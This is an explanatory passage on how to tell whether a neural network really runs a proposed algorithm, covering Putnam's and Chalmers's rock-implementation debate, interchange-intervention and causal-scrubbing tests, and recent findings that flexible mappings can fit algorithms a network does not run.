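All these comparisons tested the stand-in on the same kind of data used to choose it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, also tested new kinds of data. They trained transformers to handle balanced brackets and to complete computer code, then simplified the models, for example by grouping similar internal states together. Because the simplified versions were made from the models' internals, they had an advantage over stand-ins fitted only to a model's answers, but they still matched the originals less closely on new kinds of data than on familiar ones.

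Suppose a network learns to match brackets from training examples that never have more than four open at once. A stand-in that can remember only four open brackets may match the network perfectly on those examples. With ten open brackets, the network might still give the right answers while the stand-in fails. The network could also be the one that fails, if it has learned something that works only up to four and the stand-in follows the general rule. Friedman and colleagues found both kinds of mismatch. The second is more dangerous for anyone who relies on the network, because the stand-in makes the network look more dependable than it is.

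A short rule is most likely to fail on rare cases, because they hardly affect its score. If one case in 10,000 is unusual and the rule gets only those cases wrong, it still agrees with the model 99.99% of the time. A test on 1,000 random cases has a 90% chance of including none of them. For the same reason, people who simplify a model by removing the parts that matter little on average can lose the ones that handle rare cases. Larger random tests are an inefficient way to find such failures. It is usually better to construct cases that are likely to break the rule, as the mathematicians did with their first conjecture about knots.

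## How can one tell that a proposed algorithm is the one the network runs?

A stand-in model only has to give the same answers as the network, but to say that the network runs a particular algorithm is to say that its internal activity also goes through the algorithm's steps. To check this, researchers have to say which activity corresponds to which step. If they have enough freedom to choose, they can find an algorithm that the network doesn't run. Philosophers ran into this problem in the 1980s when they considered whether a rock could be said to run an algorithm.

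### The rock that computes

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a limited number of states by fixed rules. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the argument before answering it. Suppose a machine alternates between states A and B, and we watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Outside influences keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical condition twice. We can label its conditions during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes A, and those during the other three minutes B. The rock then goes through ABABABA, as the machine does. The same method of labelling works for any other sequence of states. If Putnam is right, it means nothing to say that a brain runs a certain program, because a rock runs it too.

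Chalmers replies that the labels must also hold in situations that did not occur. Whenever the rock is in a condition labelled A, however it got there, it must go on to one labelled B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of a rock warming in the morning sun, with its rising temperatures labelled 0, 1, 0 and 1. In the evening, a rock at the first of these temperatures may not warm to the second, so the labelling fails. States that the machine never entered during the run must also correspond to conditions of the rock that would lead to the right next state.

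This requirement is too weak. An object with a reliable clock and a dial satisfies it for every automaton that takes no input, because each combination of clock reading and dial setting can have its own label. For automata with input, a record of all past inputs can replace the clock. Suppose a device has a dial, keeps such a record, and answers 0 to everything. It would count as testing for primes, because someone could label each possible record with the state that a prime-testing program would have reached, provided that the program also always answers 0.

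Chalmers therefore requires the automaton's state to have several parts, each in its own region of the object, and the object to make the correct transition from every combination of their values. To fake this, each part would have to record the contents of all the others. A fake with three parts would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large after 100 steps. Such fakes are logically possible but will never be found in practice. Chalmers would like to exclude them too, but leaves open how.

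### Swapping values inside a network

In a neural network, researchers can make the changes that philosophers had to imagine. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explains how the theory of causal abstraction lets researchers test Chalmers's requirement experimentally. An algorithm describes a network if changing a value inside the network affects the output in the same way as changing the corresponding value in the algorithm.

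Suppose a network is said to compute (a AND b) OR c by first working out m = a AND b and then m OR c. One hand-built network that does this has two units:

h₁ = max(0, a + b − 1)

h₂ = c

The network outputs 1 if h₁ + h₂ is above zero, and 0 otherwise. For a = 0, b = 1, c = 0, it outputs 0. A researcher then runs the network on 1, 1, 0, which gives h₁ = 1, and repeats the first run with h₁ set to that value. Changing m from 0 to 1 in the algorithm changes its output to 1, and the network's output also becomes 1. Eight inputs allow 64 such swaps, and the network's output matches the algorithm's in all of them.

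A different network could compute p = a OR c and q = b OR c, and output 1 only if both are 1. It gives the same answers to all eight inputs. Someone who mistook p for m would see the expected result in the swap just described. But if they copied p from the input 1, 0, 0 instead, the algorithm would predict that the output stays at 0, because a AND b is 0 there. In fact p is 1, and the output becomes 1. p passes 44 of the 64 possible swaps, or 69%. Researchers call this share the interchange intervention accuracy, and the example shows that a wrong algorithm can get a fairly high score.

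In trained networks, a value like m rarely has its own neuron. Researchers therefore map a layer's activity to new coordinates and swap the values of one or more of them. The usual method, distributed alignment search, trains the mapping by gradient descent so that the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, such as whether both pairs match. Earlier work had found no set of neurons that represented "the first pair matches", but a simple rotation of the layer's coordinates revealed a representation of it.

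Researchers can also miss an algorithm that is there. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that they have to guess which algorithm to test, and a wrong guess may leave the real structure undiscovered.

### A mapping that does the work itself

A rotation can do only so much. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the mapping can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then pass the swap test on any network that meets five conditions:

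- the possible inputs form a list, finite or endless, as texts and digital images do;
- no two inputs produce the same activity in any layer;
- in every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

The condition that no two inputs produce the same activity plays the same role as Chalmers's record of past inputs. When it holds, the mapping can identify the input from the activity, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and select activity that leads to that output. The mapping is then running the algorithm, which the network itself may not do. The network with p and q doesn't meet this condition, because the inputs 1, 1, 0 and 0, 0, 1 both make p and q equal to 1. It would meet the condition if it had another neuron with a different value for each input,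 even if no later step used that neuron. Transformers with random weights almost always meet the condition, if one ignores rounding.

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues also tested networks that could not do the task, a case the theorem does not cover. They used language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and sentences like the one about who got the drink. With flexible mappings, a simple algorithm matched models with random weights in 100% of swaps. It also matched the two smallest trained models, which had never learned the task, though less closely.

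However, a mapping can exist and still be hard to find. In a smaller experiment, one of three algorithms matched only about half the time, no better than chance, even with a ten-layer mapping. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the mapping was still too small. The mappings for language models also failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. Linear mappings gave more sensible results, with scores that rose roughly as the largest model learned the task. But some of those scores were higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear mapping may learn part of the task itself.

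Linear mappings can go wrong in another way. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. Nothing in the model uses this neuron. A separate direction in the model's activity determines whether the next verb is "is" or "are". A linear mapping can combine the neuron and this direction into one coordinate.

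For example, suppose the gender neuron is −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman". The verb direction is −0.5 for both, since both phrases are singular, and values above zero produce "are". If the two have equal weight in the blend, copying the blended coordinate from "the woman" into "the man" raises both values by 1. The verb direction is now +0.5, and the model writes "the man are". The swap seems to show that the model uses plural verbs for women, but it never does so without the swap. Sutter and colleagues found such spurious features in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. A successful swap is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, even with a simple mapping.

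### 45,543 readings of one small network

The problem arises even without elaborate mappings. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, the parity of two binary digits. The network was small enough for them to list possible explanations and test them all.

Méloux and colleagues first ran every part of the network that connects inputs to the output as a separate network. Of these circuits, 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each of the 85, they listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates that fitted the neurons' activity, and found 535.8 readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total. They also started with formulas and looked for them in the network. XOR has many equivalent formulas, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". They tried two formulas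 and found perfect matches for both, with 159 different mappings in total.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

These figures probably overstate the problem for richer tasks. XOR has only four inputs, apart from the small amount of noise added to them, so an explanation has few chances to fail. Many of the 85 circuits must also overlap heavily. When the researchers trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, although there was no clear further drop beyond four gates. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Even choosing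 the simplest explanation left more than one candidate. If an algorithm found in a small network passes the usual tests, many others probably will too.

### What each test can catch

Ablation means switching off part of a network. It can show that the network needs the part, but not what the part computes, and backup heads like those in GPT-2 small can hide even the need for it. The score also depends on what "off" means. Suppose someone claims that the network with h₁ and h₂ uses only c, and tests this by switching off h₁:

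| Replacement for h₁ | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Zero | 88% |
| Its average, 0.25 | 63% |
| Its value for a random input | 81% on average |

With the average in place, h₁ + h₂ is always above zero, so the network always answers 1. The claim and the network are the same in all three rows. Joseph Miller and colleagues found this kind of sensitivity in real circuits in 2024. Mechanistic Validity's *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, a guide to such tests, adds that scores for individual parts also depend on the choice of prompts and don't show that the selected parts are the only ones that would work.

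Researchers have since made these tests stricter. In 2024, Michael Hanna and colleagues proposed checking both that a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour and that the parts left out of it have little effect. Researchers can also search for a mapping to an arbitrary target, such as made-up labels. If that search succeeds nearly as often as the search for the proposed algorithm, the original success comes mostly from the mapping rather than from the network. Running the search on an untrained network provides the same check.

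Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a way to test an explanation by replacing values inside the network that, if the explanation is correct, can be replaced without changing the answer. If h₁ carries only a AND b, replacing its value for the input 0, 1, 0 with its value for any other input where a AND b is 0 should leave the answer unchanged, and it does. The same claim about p in the other network fails, because replacing p's value with its value for 1, 0, 0 changes p from 0 to 1 and the answer from 0 to 1. Causal scrubbing therefore detects distinctions that the network uses and the explanation ignores. Redwood Research applied it to a small language model that continues repeated patterns and to a network that checks brackets.

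An explanation is usually scored by the share of the model's performance that remains after the replacements it permits. If a model's loss is normally 2, rises to 6 when its activity is replaced at random, and is 3 when only the permitted replacements are made, the explanation recovers 75% of the performance. But an explanation that permits very few replacements is likely to score well however little it explains. One that treats every detail of every neuron as important will recover 100% without explaining anything. The score is therefore meaningful only alongside a measure of how much the explanation leaves out.

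Predicting what a network will do with new inputs is a good way to catch a mapping that only fits its training examples, as happened with the unfamiliar names. The new inputs should differ in kind from the old ones, as they did in the tests of simplified bracket-matching models. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Jing Huang and others in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict how a model would handle variations of a task. For instance, a model that can check whether a price lies between two numbers might receive the price in Turkish lira.

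Other tools have done less well at prediction. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviour by language models and edited the prompts to find what caused it. They asked AI agents to predict the results of these edits. Agents with tools for reading the model's activity did no better than agents that only read the transcript. The tools were not proposing algorithms, so we can conclude little about circuits from this, but it shows that a description of a model's activity may look informative and still not improve anyone's predictions.

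Researchers can also rebuild part of the network by hand, as they did with curve detectors and with the neurons for modular addition. This is a demanding test because a vague explanation lacks the detail needed to set the weights. The test can still mislead if the new part only has to do the job well, as with the hand-built network for finding the second-largest number. A rebuilt part is much better evidence if it works inside the original network and reproduces its mistakes.

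### Charging for the mapping

If the mapping between a network and an algorithm can itself perform the algorithm's computation, it seems fair to count the mapping as part of the explanation. In *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, Millhouse (2019) proposes judging competing computational interpretations of a physical system by the Kolmogorov complexity of their mappings, provided the mappings meet requirements like Chalmers's about how the system would have behaved if conditions had been different.

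For the object with a clock, the obvious mapping from clock readings to the machine's states is a program that runs the machine for as many steps as the clock shows. This mapping contains the whole machine, and the object supplies only the number of steps. For an ordinary computer, the mapping can simply list which memory cell holds which variable. It doesn't need to include the program, because the computer carries out the steps.

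Likewise, the full length of an explanation of a network is the length of the algorithm, plus the mapping, plus the list of exceptions. In the experiment with pairs of objects, the flexible mapping had ten layers, while the network had three. An explanation that includes such a mapping could easily be longer than the network's weights. Simple mappings also add length. Specifying one direction in a layer with 4,096 values takes 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. That is far more than the one-sentence algorithm it may accompany, though far less than a language model. The Alignment Research Center's surprise accounting similarly counts an explanation's size against it.

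Counting bits makes it much harder to attribute an algorithm to a network that doesn't run it, but it won't settle every case. The choice of language makes little difference for a long explanation, but it could decide between two interpretations of a six-neuron network. A complicated mapping can also be correct. Chalmers notes that a computer with virtual memory runs its program even though it may store the same variable in different places at different times.

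### More than one true answer

Geiger and colleagues are willing to say that, if any mapping is allowed, a network implements every algorithm that can be mapped onto it. Others want to avoid this conclusion, but Geiger and colleagues accept it because each mapping gives someone a way to control the network. They deny, however, that every such statement is a good explanation. A good explanation should help predict what the network will do with new inputs or after more training, and a contrived mapping is unlikely to do that. This moves the dispute from whether the algorithm is "really" there to whether knowing it is useful.

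Several explanations can also be true at once without any of them being contrived. Chalmers accepts that one object can implement several automata, just as one computer can run several programs, so long as it doesn't implement every automaton. Explanations can also be true at different levels of detail. For example, a network can add and take the remainder, and do so using points on circles. But the Clock and the Pizza predict different scores, so at most one can be right about any given circle. It is harder to tell whether the rival accounts of group multiplication are compatible.

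Méloux and colleagues compare such cases to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but make identical predictions. They doubt that interpretability can always single out one explanation. However, they don't treat the explanations they counted as harmless alternatives, because all were meant to describe the same behaviour at the same level of detail, and most contradict one another about which neurons do what.

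Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network has a single ideal explanation, given by its own internal computations. They consider an explanation faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts match the network's activity at each layer. This would rule out a Clock explanation of a Pizza network, however well it predicted the network's outputs. But researchers have to translate between an algorithm's values and a layer's activity to compare them, so they still need to decide which translations to allow.
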